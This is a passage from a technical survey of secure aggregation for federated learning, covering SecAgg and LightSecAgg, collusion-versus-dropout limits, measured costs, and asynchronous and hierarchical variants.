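The coalition can remove the private mask of an honest user in the sum and the masks that user shares with colluders and dropouts. The masks shared with the other honest users in the sum remain, and they cancel only when the coalition adds the uploads of all these users. The coalition therefore learns the sum of their models and nothing more about any one of them.

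Bonawitz and colleagues prove this by constructing the simulator described earlier. They start with the real view and replace one part at a time, so that no efficient algorithm can notice any single change:

1. Replace the encrypted shares that honest users send one another with encryptions of zero. The coalition doesn't have the keys, so it cannot tell the difference if the key exchange and the encryption are secure.
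2. For each honest dropout, replace the coalition's shares of the private seed with shares of zero. Fewer than t shares have the same distribution whatever the secret is, so this step changes nothing that anyone could measure.
3. The view now depends on each of these seeds only through the mask it generates. Replace those masks with truly random numbers. A model plus a uniformly random number is itself uniformly random, so the simulator no longer needs the dropouts' models.
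4. For each honest user in the sum, replace the coalition's shares of the mask key with shares of zero. As with the private seeds, fewer than t shares look the same whatever the secret is.
5. Pick one honest user in the sum and replace the masks that this user shares with the other honest users in the sum with random numbers. Their uploads now look random apart from their total, so the simulator can draw random numbers that add up to the honest users' sum, z.

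One honest user is enough in the final step, because each of the other honest users in the sum shares a mask with this user and so gets their own fresh random number. The security assumption for the key exchange covers attackers who see only public keys, so the proof must remove the shares of the mask keys from the view before it can apply that assumption to the pairwise masks.

If fewer than t uploads arrive, the honest users send no shares in the last exchange, so the coalition cannot rebuild anyone's private seed. The proof then treats every honest user as a dropout and ends after the third step, without using z.

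The number of colluders matters only in the proof step that replaces shares with shares of zero. The other replacements rely on the security of the encryption, the key exchange or the pseudorandom generator. This is why the collusion threshold in SecAgg is exactly t − 1. The server also needs t answers to finish the round, so raising t reduces the number of dropouts the protocol can tolerate.

### What t colluding users can do

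The protection fails if t users collude. After the sharing step, they hold t shares of each user's private seed and of each user's mask key, so they can rebuild all of these secrets on their own. If the server gives them the uploads, they can compute every mask and read each user's model, including the models of dropouts whose uploads arrived late.

For example, in a cohort of 1,000 with t = 501 and no dropouts, 500 users who collude with the server can subtract their own models from the total and learn the sum of the 500 honest models. If one more user joins them, the coalition can read each of the 499 remaining models separately. The honest users would see nothing unusual, because the coalition can do all of this after the round without sending them any messages.

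The colluders do not need to coordinate during the round. If the server keeps the uploads and the phones keep their shares, someone who later obtains the shares from t phones can still unmask that round. Users can prevent this by deleting their shares when the round ends. Shares from different rounds cannot be combined if each user draws new keys and a new private seed for every round, as in the implementation by Rajabi and Toorani. An attacker with 300 shares from one round and 300 from another then has only 300 shares of each secret, which is too few for t = 501.

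### How dropouts slow the server down

SecAgg's recovery method adds to the server's computing time. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues measured a single-threaded Java prototype on a 3.5 GHz workstation. Each model had 100,000 entries of 24 bits. They simulated dropouts at the point where they require the most computation, after users had shared their secrets but before they uploaded. The measured times exclude network delays. The correction formula determines how many masks the server must generate.

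| Users | Dropouts | Masks the server generates | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 2.0 seconds |
| 500 | 10% | 22,950 | 62 seconds |
| 500 | 30% | 52,850 | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 4.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90,900 | 181 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30% | 210,700 | 414 seconds |

The server expands one private seed for each user in the sum. For each dropout, it also expands one pairwise seed per user in the sum. With 1,000 users and 300 dropouts, that is 700 private masks and 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairwise masks. Unmasking took 412 of the 414 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per mask. The time per mask was about the same with 10% dropouts.

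With 1,000 users, each user's device needed 1.7 seconds of computation, and this changed little with the number of dropouts. When the prototype ran between data centres in different places, with 1,000 users and no deliberate dropouts, the whole protocol took the server 28 seconds, including network delays and waiting.

Dropout rates of 6% to 10% were normal in Google's phone system, so the 10% rows are closer to ordinary use than the rows without dropouts. Three minutes per round for a small model is a long time if training takes thousands of rounds, and the time grows in proportion to model size. Bonawitz and colleagues expected a faster pseudorandom generator to help considerably, since the prototype spent almost all its computing time expanding seeds. But even with a faster generator, doubling the cohort at a fixed dropout rate would roughly quadruple the number of masks.

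These timings are now mainly of historical interest. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original SecAgg out of its speed comparison because of SecAgg's "well documented inefficiency". It compares its protocol with later ones, including SecAgg+, a version from *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) in which each user exchanges masks and shares with only some of the others.

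Rajabi and Toorani compared the original protocol with a sparse variant in which each client had 11 neighbours, using 70 simulated clients and a model of about 60,000 parameters. Over 100 rounds, the server took 803 seconds with the original and 40 seconds with the variant. This was a single run without deliberate dropouts, so the server had no pairwise masks to rebuild. The difference probably came largely from rebuilding secrets, each of which took 36 shares in the original and 6 in the variant.

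When users drop out, most of the original protocol's running time goes to computing the leftover masks one by one, although the server needs only their total.

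## LightSecAgg: recovering the sum of the masks in one step

In LightSecAgg, which So and colleagues published in 2022, each user hides their model with a single random mask of their own, and there are no pairwise masks. Users exchange coded shares of these masks before unmasking. The server then needs only the sum of the surviving users' masks, which it computes directly from the shares. The work of computing this sum does not grow with the number of dropouts.

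### Three users and one dropout

So and colleagues explain the protocol with three users, T = 1 and D = 1, so any two users must be able to finish the round. With the same local models as before (3, 5 and 2, wrapped at 17), suppose the masks are 4, 7 and 12. Each user also draws a second random number, n, and turns the mask z into three shares, one for each user:

| Mask of | z | n | Share for user 1: −z + n | Share for user 2: 2z + n | Share for user 3: z + n |
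|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| User 2 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| User 3 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 4 |

The masked models are 7, 12 and 14. If user 1 drops out before uploading, the server holds 12 and 14, which add up to 26 and wrap to 9. It asks each of the other two users for the sum of the shares they hold of the survivors' masks. User 2 sends 15 + 16, which wraps to 14, and user 3 sends 8 + 4 = 12. The first number is 2(z_2 + z_3) + (n_2 + n_3) and the second is (z_2 + z_3) + (n_2 + n_3), so their difference, 2, is the sum of the two masks (7 + 12 = 19, which wraps to 2). The server subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, the sum of the local models 5 and 2. In SecAgg, the server would have to generate four masks here.

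One share reveals nothing about the mask, as in Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. User 3 holds the share 14 from user 1, and for each of the 17 possible masks, exactly one value of n would produce that share.

Two shares of the same mask reveal it. Users 2 and 3 together hold 1 and 14 from user 1, and 1 − 14 wraps to 4, which is user 1's mask. This is why the example tolerates only one colluder, and why users must add their shares before sending them. If users 2 and 3 sent their shares separately, the server could compute their masks, 15 − 8 = 7 and 16 − 4 = 12, and read both models. From the two totals it learns only that the masks add up to 2 and the extra random numbers to 10. User 2's mask could still be anything from 0 to 16, with user 3's mask making up the difference.

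The same holds if all three users stay and user 3 colludes with the server. Together they can work out that z_1 + z_2 = 11 and n_1 + n_2 = 11, and user 3 holds the shares z_1 + n_1 = 14 and z_2 + n_2 = 8. For every possible z_1, exactly one choice of z_2, n_1 and n_2 satisfies all four equations, so all 17 values of z_1 remain equally likely.

If user 1's upload of 7 arrives late, it stays hidden because nobody has sent the server anything about user 1's mask. A LightSecAgg server, unlike a SecAgg server, never rebuilds the secrets of users who drop out, so one mask per user is enough.

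### The general construction

For larger cohorts, the designer picks U, the number of users the server must hear from at the end, so that

N − D ≥ U > T.

Such a U exists whenever T + D < N, which is a limit on every protocol of this kind. Let d be the number of parameters in the model. A round then works as follows:

1. Each user draws a random mask of length d and cuts it into U − T pieces. They add T purely random pieces of the same length, which makes U pieces in all.
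2. They mix the pieces into N shares, one per user. User j's share is w_1j p_1 + w_2j p_2 + … + w_Uj p_U, where p_1, …, p_U are the pieces and the weights w are public and the same for everyone. The shares travel encrypted through the server.
3. After training, each user uploads their model plus their mask.
4. The server announces whose uploads arrived. Each remaining user adds up the shares of those users' masks and sends the total.
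5. From any U totals, the server solves for the sums of the pieces. It joins the first U − T of these into the sum of the masks and subtracts it from the sum of the uploads.

The weights form a matrix with U rows and N columns. Coding theorists call such a matrix maximum distance separable (MDS) if any U of its columns give a system of U equations with exactly one solution. With an MDS matrix, any U shares determine all U pieces. Everyone uses the same weights, so adding the shares of several masks gives a share of the sum of those masks, and any U of these summed shares determine that sum.

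Secrecy also requires the matrix to be T-private, which means that the T rows that multiply the random pieces are MDS on their own. T colluders hold T shares of another user's mask. If they guess a mask and subtract its contribution from the shares, they are left with T equations in the T random pieces. These equations have exactly one solution whatever the guess, so every mask fits the shares equally well.

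An MDS matrix without this second property can leak the masks. In the three-user example, the weights on (z, n) are (−1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1). If user 3's weights were (1, 0) instead, any two users could still recover the masks, but user 3 would receive everyone's mask directly.

One matrix with both properties gives user j the weights 1, j, j², …, j^(U−1), as long as the numbers wrap around at a prime larger than N. This is Shamir's curve with U − T pieces of the mask among its coefficients instead of a single secret. When U = T + 1, it is the same as Shamir's scheme.

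Packing several pieces into one curve makes the shares shorter, but it also means that privacy is lost gradually above the threshold. In Shamir's scheme, a single share beyond the threshold reveals the whole secret. With N = 200, T = 100 and U = 140, the LightSecAgg mask has 40 pieces. If 101 users collude with the server, they learn one weighted combination of each group of 40 parameters in each model. If 140 collude, they can read every parameter.

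Zhao and Sun's earlier protocol also recovers only the sum of the masks, but its trusted third party must prepare separate random numbers for every possible set of survivors. By So and colleagues' formula, that protocol would need 604,680 random pieces for 20 users with T = 10 and U = 14, compared with 280 in LightSecAgg.

### What it costs

Each share has length d/(U − T), so the cost depends on the gap between U and T. With 200 users, T = 100 and U = 140:

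| Step | Formula, in model lengths | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each user sends shares before the upload | N/(U − T) | about 5 |
| Each user stores their mask and everyone's shares | 1 + N/(U − T) | 6 |
| Each user uploads a masked model and one total | 1 + 1/(U − T) | 1.025 |
| The server receives totals to recover the masks | U/(U − T) | 3.5 |

To decode, the server performs on the order of U log U/(U − T) operations per parameter, or about 25 in this case. With ten times as many users in the same proportions, this rises only to about 37. A SecAgg server with 200 users and 60 dropouts generates 8,540 masks, and with ten times as many users and dropouts it would generate about 100 times that number.

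The disadvantage, shown in the first row of the table, is that LightSecAgg users exchange shares of whole masks, not of short secrets as in SecAgg. For a model with 1.2 million parameters of four bytes each, every user in this example sends about 24 megabytes before the upload, and the server relays 4.8 gigabytes. Vithana and Calmon (2024), in *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation*, object that LightSecAgg users must transmit entire model-length vectors during both preparation and dropout recovery. This is true of the preparation, but in the recovery step each user sends only one total, which is a fortieth of the model here and reaches full length only if U = T + 1.

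Sharing a short seed for each mask would not avoid this. Users could add their seed shares so that the server rebuilds only the sum of the seeds, but an ordinary pseudorandom generator would not expand that sum into the sum of the masks.

*SwiftAgg+* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues, 2022) cuts the traffic by having users send each other shares of their local models, without masks, and add the shares among themselves before anything reaches the server. With the numbers above, each user sends up to 5 model lengths in total instead of about 6, and the server receives 3.5 instead of more than 200. But SwiftAgg+ assumes private links between users, which phones generally lack.

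### Measurements in 2022

So and colleagues ran LightSecAgg, SecAgg and SecAgg+ on Amazon cloud machines, which they consider comparable to smartphones, with up to 200 users and T = N/2. Randomly chosen users dropped out after uploading their masked models. The times below, in seconds, are for 200 users and an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. Training took another 23 seconds.

| Protocol and phase | 10% dropouts | 30% dropouts | 50% dropouts |
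|---|---|---|---|
| LightSecAgg, preparation | 69 | 69 | 191 |
| LightSecAgg, recovery | 41 | 41 | 65 |
| SecAgg, preparation | 96 | 99 | 103 |
| SecAgg, recovery | 911 | 1,499 | 2,087 |
| SecAgg+, preparation | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| SecAgg+, recovery | 379 | 437 | 496 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from recovery. The best setting was U = 0.7N for both 10% and 30% dropouts, so LightSecAgg's results in these two columns are almost identical. At 50%, U can be only just above T, so each share is about as long as the model and preparation takes almost three times as long. With 200 users, 100 colluders and 100 dropouts, no U satisfies N − D ≥ U > T, so those runs must have used a slightly lower T or slightly fewer dropouts.

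The paper's headline result is that LightSecAgg was 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as SecAgg and 2.9 to 4.4 times as fast as SecAgg+. These figures are for whole training rounds in which users prepare their masks while they train, and they all come from this one classifier at different connection speeds. The 12.7 figure is for 30% dropouts. The same timings give a speedup over SecAgg of about 8 with 10% or 50% dropouts, and a speedup over SecAgg+ of only about 2 with 50%.

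So and colleagues tested three other image tasks, with models from 7,850 to 5.3 million parameters. The largest model, trained on photographs of landmarks, had the smallest speedup, 3.4 times over SecAgg and 1.7 times over SecAgg+, because training took up most of the round. For aggregation alone, the speedups were about 13 and 4 times on all four tasks.

### What newer protocols have measured

Newer protocols also recover only a sum, but involve fewer users in the recovery and often go back to short secrets. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses a generator for which the masks from two seeds add up to the mask from the sum of the seeds. Each user sends a masked model together with shares of a short seed for a small committee of other users, and is then finished. The committee members add the shares, and the server rebuilds the sum of the seeds and expands it into a single mask.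 With 1,000 users, the server needed 0.31 seconds of computation.

Fast generators of this kind provide only computational secrecy, and their masks add up only approximately. Zhou (2026) notes in *NFSA* that the error grows with the number of users, so earlier protocols reserve extra space in every number they send. NFSA reduces this overhead and removes the need for the server to relay shares. With 100 users, it cut the committee's communication nearly a hundredfold compared with existing methods.

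DisAgg, by Mehmood and colleagues, keeps LightSecAgg's style of coding but applies it to the models instead of the masks and sends the shares only to a random committee. In simulations with vectors of 1,000 and 10,000 entries, the time per round grew least with cohort size for DisAgg, second least for OPA, and faster for LightSecAgg and SecAgg+. Letting LightSecAgg users prepare their masks during training made almost no difference in these tests.

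With 100,000 users and vectors of 100,000 entries, a DisAgg round took 65 seconds and an OPA round took 298. Mehmood and colleagues measured computation on one machine and estimated the network time, so these times cannot be compared with those from 2022. Their vectors were also much shorter than those for So and colleagues' larger models.

DisAgg puts the burden on the committee. With 10,000 users and 10,000 entries, each of the 220 members downloads about 16 megabytes per round. With a million users and a million entries, the fastest setting would require over 12 gigabytes, although a larger committee can reduce this to 269 megabytes with some loss of speed. When 40% of the users had 3G connections, DisAgg was 20–30% slower than OPA.

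### Users who report at different times

In a synchronous round, everyone waits for the slowest phone that has not been declared a dropout. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) found in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* that synchronous training gains little from having more than a few hundred users train in parallel. Their method, FedBuff, lets users start and finish at any time. The server collects updates in a buffer and changes the shared model once the buffer holds K of them.

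SecAgg does not work in this setting. Two users' pairwise masks cancel only if both users belong to the same round, because each pair agrees on a new seed every round. With a buffer, nobody knows in advance whose updates will be aggregated together. FedBuff relies on protected hardware for privacy, and the hardware's limited memory restricts the buffer size.

LightSecAgg masks do not have to cancel, and shares of masks from different rounds, such as 5 and 8, can be added as long as both users used the same weights. Users label each share with its round, and when the buffer is full, the server tells them which shares to add. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) presents an earlier version of this design, which works with any buffer size.

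The server usually gives less weight to old updates, and the masks can be weighted the same way. Suppose the server counts user 2's model twice because it is fresher than user 3's. The target is 2 · 5 + 2 = 12, and the uploads give 2 · 12 + 14 = 38, which wraps to 4. User 2 sends 2 · 15 + 16, which wraps to 12, and user 3 sends 2 · 8 + 4, which wraps to 3. The difference, 9, is the weighted sum of the masks, and 4 − 9 wraps to 12. Real weights are fractions, which So and colleagues multiply by 64 and round. An update three rounds old might have a weight of 1/4, which becomes 16.

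A small buffer weakens the protection because the sum covers only K models, so guaranteeing two honest survivors requires K − T ≥ 2. A buffer of 10 therefore allows at most eight colluders, even if the shares are constructed for a larger T.

With 100 users and a buffer of 10, LightSecAgg reached almost the same accuracy as FedBuff without masks, but So and colleagues did not time it. Wang, Yang and Li (2024) timed it in *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning*, with 32 users training at once and random delays. Under the longest delays, asynchronous LightSecAgg took 2,055 seconds to reach 75% accuracy on handwritten characters, compared with 1,229 for the synchronous version and 1,434 for SecAgg. It was a little faster than both only on the smallest model. Wang and colleagues point out that every user must still share masks with all the others, and that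 users must still be online together for the recovery step.

Their own protocol took 476 seconds, compared with 422 without protection. Users fill the buffer one at a time, and each leaves encrypted mask seeds for later users, so nobody has to return for a recovery step. But a trusted authority issues the decryption keys, and if it gave them to the server, the server could unmask every model.

Federated learning can also cope with slow connections without asynchronous training. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) presents a secure aggregation protocol for networks with unpredictable delays that keeps training in rounds, partly because of evidence that asynchronous training may widen differences in privacy and fairness between users.

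## Why tolerating more colluders means tolerating fewer dropouts

LightSecAgg tolerates any T colluders and D dropouts among N users as long as T + D < N, and SecAgg has the same range against an honest-but-curious server. With a reconstruction threshold of t, SecAgg withstands t − 1 colluders and N − t dropouts. These add up to N − 1, so raising t by one allows one more colluder and one fewer dropout. In a cohort of 100, t = 51 allows 50 colluders and 49 dropouts, while t = 71 allows 70 colluders and 29 dropouts.

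Zhao and Sun proved that no protocol of this kind can do better. Their condition is U > T, so the users who stay to the end must outnumber the colluders. Since U can be at most N − D, this requires T + D < N.

### Colluders who can finish the round by themselves

Suppose a protocol for three users tolerates two dropouts and one colluder, so that T + D = 3. The server must then be able to finish a round with the help of a single user. For example, suppose the users' models are 3, 5 and 2. If user 3 drops out before uploading and user 2 drops out just after uploading, the server must compute 3 + 5 = 8 from the uploads of users 1 and 2 and a recovery message from user 1.

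Now suppose that nobody drops out and that user 1 colludes with the server. The server obtains the correct sum, 10. Subtracting user 1's model, 3, leaves 7, which is all the coalition should learn about the other two models. But user 1 can also write the recovery message for the case above, in which only users 1 and 2 survive, because that message depends only on the list of survivors and on what user 1 already holds. The server combines it with the uploads from users 1 and 2 and gets 8. Subtracting 3 gives user 2's model, 5, so user 3's model must be 2.

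The attack works whenever U ≤ T, because the coalition then includes enough users to finish the recovery for any list it chooses. With 100 users, U = T = 50 and no dropouts, the coalition can finish the recovery once for all 100 users and again for a list that leaves out user 100. The difference between the two sums is user 100's model. The coalition can do the same for each of the other 49 honest users, and nobody outside it would notice.

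Zhao and Sun's formal proof uses the smallest lists that work. The real list has U + 2 users, of whom U collude. It needs two honest users because, with only one, the correct sum would by itself reveal that user's model. The imagined list has U + 1 users. Privacy requires that the coalition's view add no information about the sum for the imagined list, but correctness requires that the same view determine that sum, since U users must always be enough to finish. For a model with L entries, these requirements together imply 0 ≥ L, which is impossible.

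The coalition needs no unusual computing power for this, since it only runs the protocol's own recovery with a different list. The limit therefore also applies to protocols with computational secrecy, such as SecAgg. Zhao and Sun note that their results still hold if the protocol may fail or leak a little, as long as the error and the leakage become negligible relative to the length of the model. A protocol can avoid the limit if recovery also requires a party that the coalition cannot imitate, such as a trusted authority or protected hardware, but users then have to trust that party.

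When U > T, the colluders lack at least one of the recovery messages they need for every list, and each honest user sends a recovery message for only one list. A server that lies about who dropped out can try to collect recovery messages for two lists, so the limit against such a server is tighter.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* treats missing the upload and missing the recovery as separate events, and users who missed the upload may return for the recovery. The recovery can then tolerate at most N − T − 1 absences, however many uploads arrived. With T = 50 in a cohort of 100, at least 51 users must take part in the recovery, but the sum may contain as few as one upload. A sum of one upload is that user's model, so users need a separate rule for refusing to help when too few uploads arrive. SecAgg users send no shares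 if fewer than t uploads arrive.

### The least that users can send

Zhao and Sun also found that, in a protocol with unconditional secrecy, each user must upload at least one full model length and then send at least 1/(U − T) of a model in the recovery step. Neither minimum depends on the size of the cohort, and LightSecAgg reaches both by using coded shares.

The upload has to be as long as the model because the user may drop out right after sending it. The sum must still include that user's model, and nobody else knows it, so the upload must contain all of it.

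The minimum for the recovery step follows from the attack above. Suppose the survivor list has U users, all of whom answer, and any T of them could be colluders. In another run, with one more user on the list, the colluders would hold the same uploads and could write their own T answers for the shorter list. Privacy requires that they learn nothing about the shorter list's sum from these uploads and answers. The uploads and any T answers therefore contain no information about that sum, so the other U − T answers must supply all of it. Since the sum is as long as a model, these answers must average at least 1/(U − T) of a model each.

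Each user's message therefore gets longer as T approaches U. With U = 70 and T = 50, the model is split across 20 answers, so each is one-twentieth of the model's length. With U = 51 and T = 50, each answer has to be as long as the whole model. Nobody knows in advance which users collude, so every user has to send a message of that length.

SecAgg avoids this cost because it derives its masks from short secrets, which also makes its secrecy only computational. In the recovery step, a user in a cohort of 100 sends one 256-bit share for each user in the cohort, about 3 kilobytes in total, regardless of the model's length.

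The minimums also depend on the assumption that every possible model is equally likely. If the server knows more about the models, users can sometimes send less. Zhao and Sun give an example with two users, no dropouts and arithmetic that wraps around at 11. User 1's value is 5, 8 or 10, and user 2's is 0, 2 or 5. The nine combinations produce only seven different sums. User 1 can recode 5, 8 and 10 as 0, 1 and 3, and user 2 can recode 0, 2 and 5 as 4, 6 and 0, with arithmetic that wraps around at 7. The combinations 5 + 5, 8 + 2 and 10 + 0 all give 10 before recoding and 0 after it. The other six sums remain distinct, so the server can translate the result back. Each user sends one of seven numbers instead of one of 11, and no method can do better in this case. For most distributions, nobody knows the minimum, even with two users.

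### What this means for 100 users

Suppose a cohort of 100 users must withstand 50 colluders. The table shows the overhead, in model lengths, of planning for different numbers of dropouts, using the largest U that each allows. The last column shows how much each LightSecAgg user sends to the others before uploading.

| Planned dropouts D | U | U − T | Each user sends in the recovery | Server receives in the recovery | Each user sends before the upload |
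|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 40 | 1/40 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 1/30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 1/20 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 1/10 | 6 | 10 |
| 48 | 52 | 2 | 1/2 | 26 | 50 |
| 49 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

For the 4.8-megabyte classifier from the LightSecAgg measurements, planning for 30 dropouts requires each user to send about 24 megabytes of shares beforehand and a 240-kilobyte recovery message later. Planning for 49 raises these to 475 and 4.8 megabytes. Both amounts double when the planned number of dropouts rises from 30 to 40, and also when it rises from 48 to 49.

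The difference U − T is also the smallest number of honest users whose models can end up in the sum. A larger difference therefore reduces the work of recovery and raises the minimum number of honest users' models that each honest user's model is mixed with. Planning for 49 dropouts requires the most recovery work and gives the least privacy.

Limiting how much each user sends in the recovery also limits T + D. If each user is to send no more than 1/20 of a model, U − T must be at least 20, so with 100 users T + D can be at most 80. That allows 50 colluders and 30 dropouts, or 70 colluders and 10 dropouts. On Google's phones, where 6% to 10% of users normally dropped out, the second choice would leave no margin for a round with more dropouts than usual. With five hospitals, T + D can be at most 4, or 3 if two honest hospitals must always remain in the sum.

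### Paying only for the dropouts that occur

A designer has to choose U before the round, without knowing how many users will drop out. If fewer drop out than planned, the recovery messages are longer than necessary, and if more do, the round fails. The adaptive scheme in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (October 2026) removes this choice. Users send their recovery messages in pieces until the server tells them it has enough.

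If S users miss the recovery step, the remaining N − S users each send 1/(N − T − S) of a model, so the server receives

(N − S) / (N − T − S)

model lengths in total. With 100 users and T = 50, the totals compare as follows with those of protocols that fix U in advance:

| Users missing in the recovery | Adaptive scheme | Planned for 30 dropouts | Planned for 49 dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 51 |
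| 10 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 51 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 51 |
| 40 | 6 | fails | 51 |
| 49 | 51 | fails | 51 |

Recovery requires less data when it uses more answers, because T answers' worth of data is always overhead. Suppose T = 50. If 100 users answer, each answer is 1/50 the size of a model, so the overhead is one model. If only 70 answer, each answer is 1/20 the size of a model, so the overhead is 2.5 models.

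The paper illustrates the method with five users and T = 2. Each user's mask consists of six numbers, c_1 to c_6. As in Shamir's scheme, the user hides them among the coefficients of random curves and gives every other user one point on each curve. There are six curves:

| Curve | Random coefficients | Numbers from the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | c_1, c_2, c_3 |
| B | 2 | c_4, c_5, c_6 |
| C | 2 | c_3, c_6 |
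| D | 2 | c_2 |
| E | 2 | c_5 |
| F | 2 | c_6 |

The two random coefficients on each curve hide the mask from two colluders. During recovery, each user adds up the points it holds for everyone whose upload arrived, as in LightSecAgg.

If all five users answer, they send their points on A and B. Each curve has five coefficients, so five points determine it and the server gets the whole sum of the masks. If one user is missing, the server has only four points on each curve, so the others also send their points on C. C has four coefficients, so four points determine it and give the server c_3 and c_6. That leaves four unknown coefficients in each of A and B, so four points are enough for them too.

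If two users are missing, the remaining three also send their points on D, E and F. From three points on each, the server finds c_2, c_5 and c_6. Once it knows c_6, it can solve C with three points and find c_3. It then knows two of the five coefficients of both A and B, and can find the other three from the three points on each.

The server therefore receives 10 numbers when no users are missing, 12 when one is missing, and 18 when two are. The model has six numbers, so these totals are 1.67, 2 and 3 times its length. A protocol with fixed messages that also had to handle two missing users would always send the server 3 times the model's length.

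The price is in the preparation. In the example, each user sends every other user six numbers, as many as the mask itself contains. With 100 users and T = 50, this comes to 99 model lengths per user before the upload, the same as for LightSecAgg with 49 planned dropouts. Much of this cost is unavoidable. The paper proves that a protocol with unconditional secrecy that handles every possible pattern of dropouts has to send at least

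N(N − 1)(N − T) / (2(N − T − 1))

model lengths of key material in total. For 100 users and T = 50, that is about 5,050, or 50 per user, so the scheme is within a factor of two of the minimum.

A designer can keep the preparation short by not covering the largest numbers of dropouts. The pieces that cover up to S dropouts add up to 1/(N − T − S) of a model. If users prepare pieces for only up to 30 dropouts, each share is 1/20 of a model long, as in LightSecAgg with 30 planned dropouts. Recovery then takes between 2 and 3.5 model lengths of data, depending on how many users drop out. This looks like the most useful form of the scheme, although it saves little data compared with the 100 masked models the server receives in the same round.

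### Why the recovery step is always necessary

In the basic scheme with pairwise masks, the masks cancel when everyone uploads, and the server needs nothing else. The October 2026 paper proves that a protocol that tolerates dropouts cannot work this way. It cannot save recovery messages for rounds where somebody drops out, so it needs them even when everyone uploads.

Because an upload can arrive late, the uploads alone must never reveal the sum, even in rounds where everyone responds. If all three uploads together revealed a sum of 10, a server that had already recovered 8 without a slow user 3 could wait for the third upload and subtract to learn that user's value, 2. With 100 users and T = 50, the recovery messages must therefore total at least 2 model lengths in the best case.

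If a protocol does not have to tolerate any dropouts, one masked upload per user is enough. In *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum key material N users must exchange beforehand is N(N − 1)/(N − T) model lengths in total. For 100 users and T = 50, that is 198 model lengths, or about 2 per user, compared with at least 50 per user for a protocol that handles every pattern of dropouts.

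Yi and colleagues also show that keys shared between pairs of users are enough to reach this minimum. On average, each pair needs a string of random numbers only 1/25 the length of the model, whereas each pair in SecAgg expands a mask as long as the model. The difference disappears at T = N − 2, where each pair needs a full-length mask.

The minimum communication and randomness needed to handle dropouts are not fully known. For the recovery step, the minimum is unknown when nobody misses that step but at most T uploads arrived. With 100 users and T = 50, this would mean that at least half the users failed to upload and then all of them came back, which is unlikely in practice. For the preparation step, a gap of up to a factor of two remains. The minimum key material that users must send is known exactly only for T = N − 2. The minimum randomness that they must generate is known when N is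 at least 2T + 1, where the adaptive scheme reaches it.

### Networks without a server, or with relays

Users can also aggregate their models without a server by broadcasting messages to one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, study such a network, in which every user who stays to the end works out the sum. They show that secure aggregation is impossible if U ≤ T + 1. Otherwise, each user must broadcast at least one full model length, and then at least 1/(U − T − 1) of a model length during recovery.

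The extra 1 is there because the curious party in a network without a server is itself a user, with its own keys and shares, and colludes with T others. Together they hold the secrets of T + 1 users, so they can finish the recovery alone if U is T + 1 or less. With 100 users and T = 50, such a network can plan for at most 48 dropouts, and at that limit each user sends a full model in the recovery. With 30 planned dropouts, each sends 1/19 of a model, compared with 1/20 without the extra 1.

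When a broadcast network replaces the server, every user receives all the uploads, so a large enough group of colluders can read the other users' models without outside help, which users in SecAgg cannot do.

Many networks have a server but route traffic through relay stations, each serving its own group of users. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion Resilience*, allow both users and entire relays to drop out. They also require that a relay learn nothing from the messages it forwards, even if it colludes with T users. Suppose that at least r relays remain, each with at least v of its users. Secure aggregation is then possible exactly when

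r · v > T.

Since r · v is the smallest number of users who can remain, this is the condition U > T again. Suppose 100 users are split into ten groups of ten, and at least eight relays remain with at least seven users each. Then at least 56 users remain, so the protocol can withstand up to 55 colluders. If r · v is at most T, the coalition can finish the recovery for two lists that differ by one whole relay. Subtracting the two sums reveals the total for that relay's group, which the server should never see separately.

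The theorem in Li and colleagues gives the minimum each user must send in the recovery step as v/(r·v − T) of a model. This appears to be a mistake. With r = v = T = 2, the formula gives a whole model, but each user in their own example sends only half of one, which is 1/(r·v − T). For the network of 100 users with T = 50, this smaller formula gives 1/6 of a model per user.

Each relay in their scheme forwards the messages of v users, so it sends 7/6 of a model length to the server. They prove that it must send at least one model length, but the minimum in this case is unknown. Their scheme is optimal if v divides T. With T = 49, for example, each relay has to send exactly one model length.

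## When the server breaks the protocol

The guarantees so far assume a server that follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. A malicious server can misreport who has dropped out to collect shares that honest users would otherwise withhold. Raising the reconstruction threshold prevents this, but the protocol then tolerates fewer dropouts. The server can also send different models to different users so that the sum contains only one user's update. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this attack, because the server manipulates the inputs and the protocol still sums them correctly.

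### Lying about who dropped out

Bonawitz and colleagues first narrow down what a malicious server can do in SecAgg. Users sign their public keys, and encrypt and authenticate the shares they send one another. As long as users can check that the keys belong to real users, the server cannot read, change or forge these shares. It can only withhold them or lie about who is still taking part.

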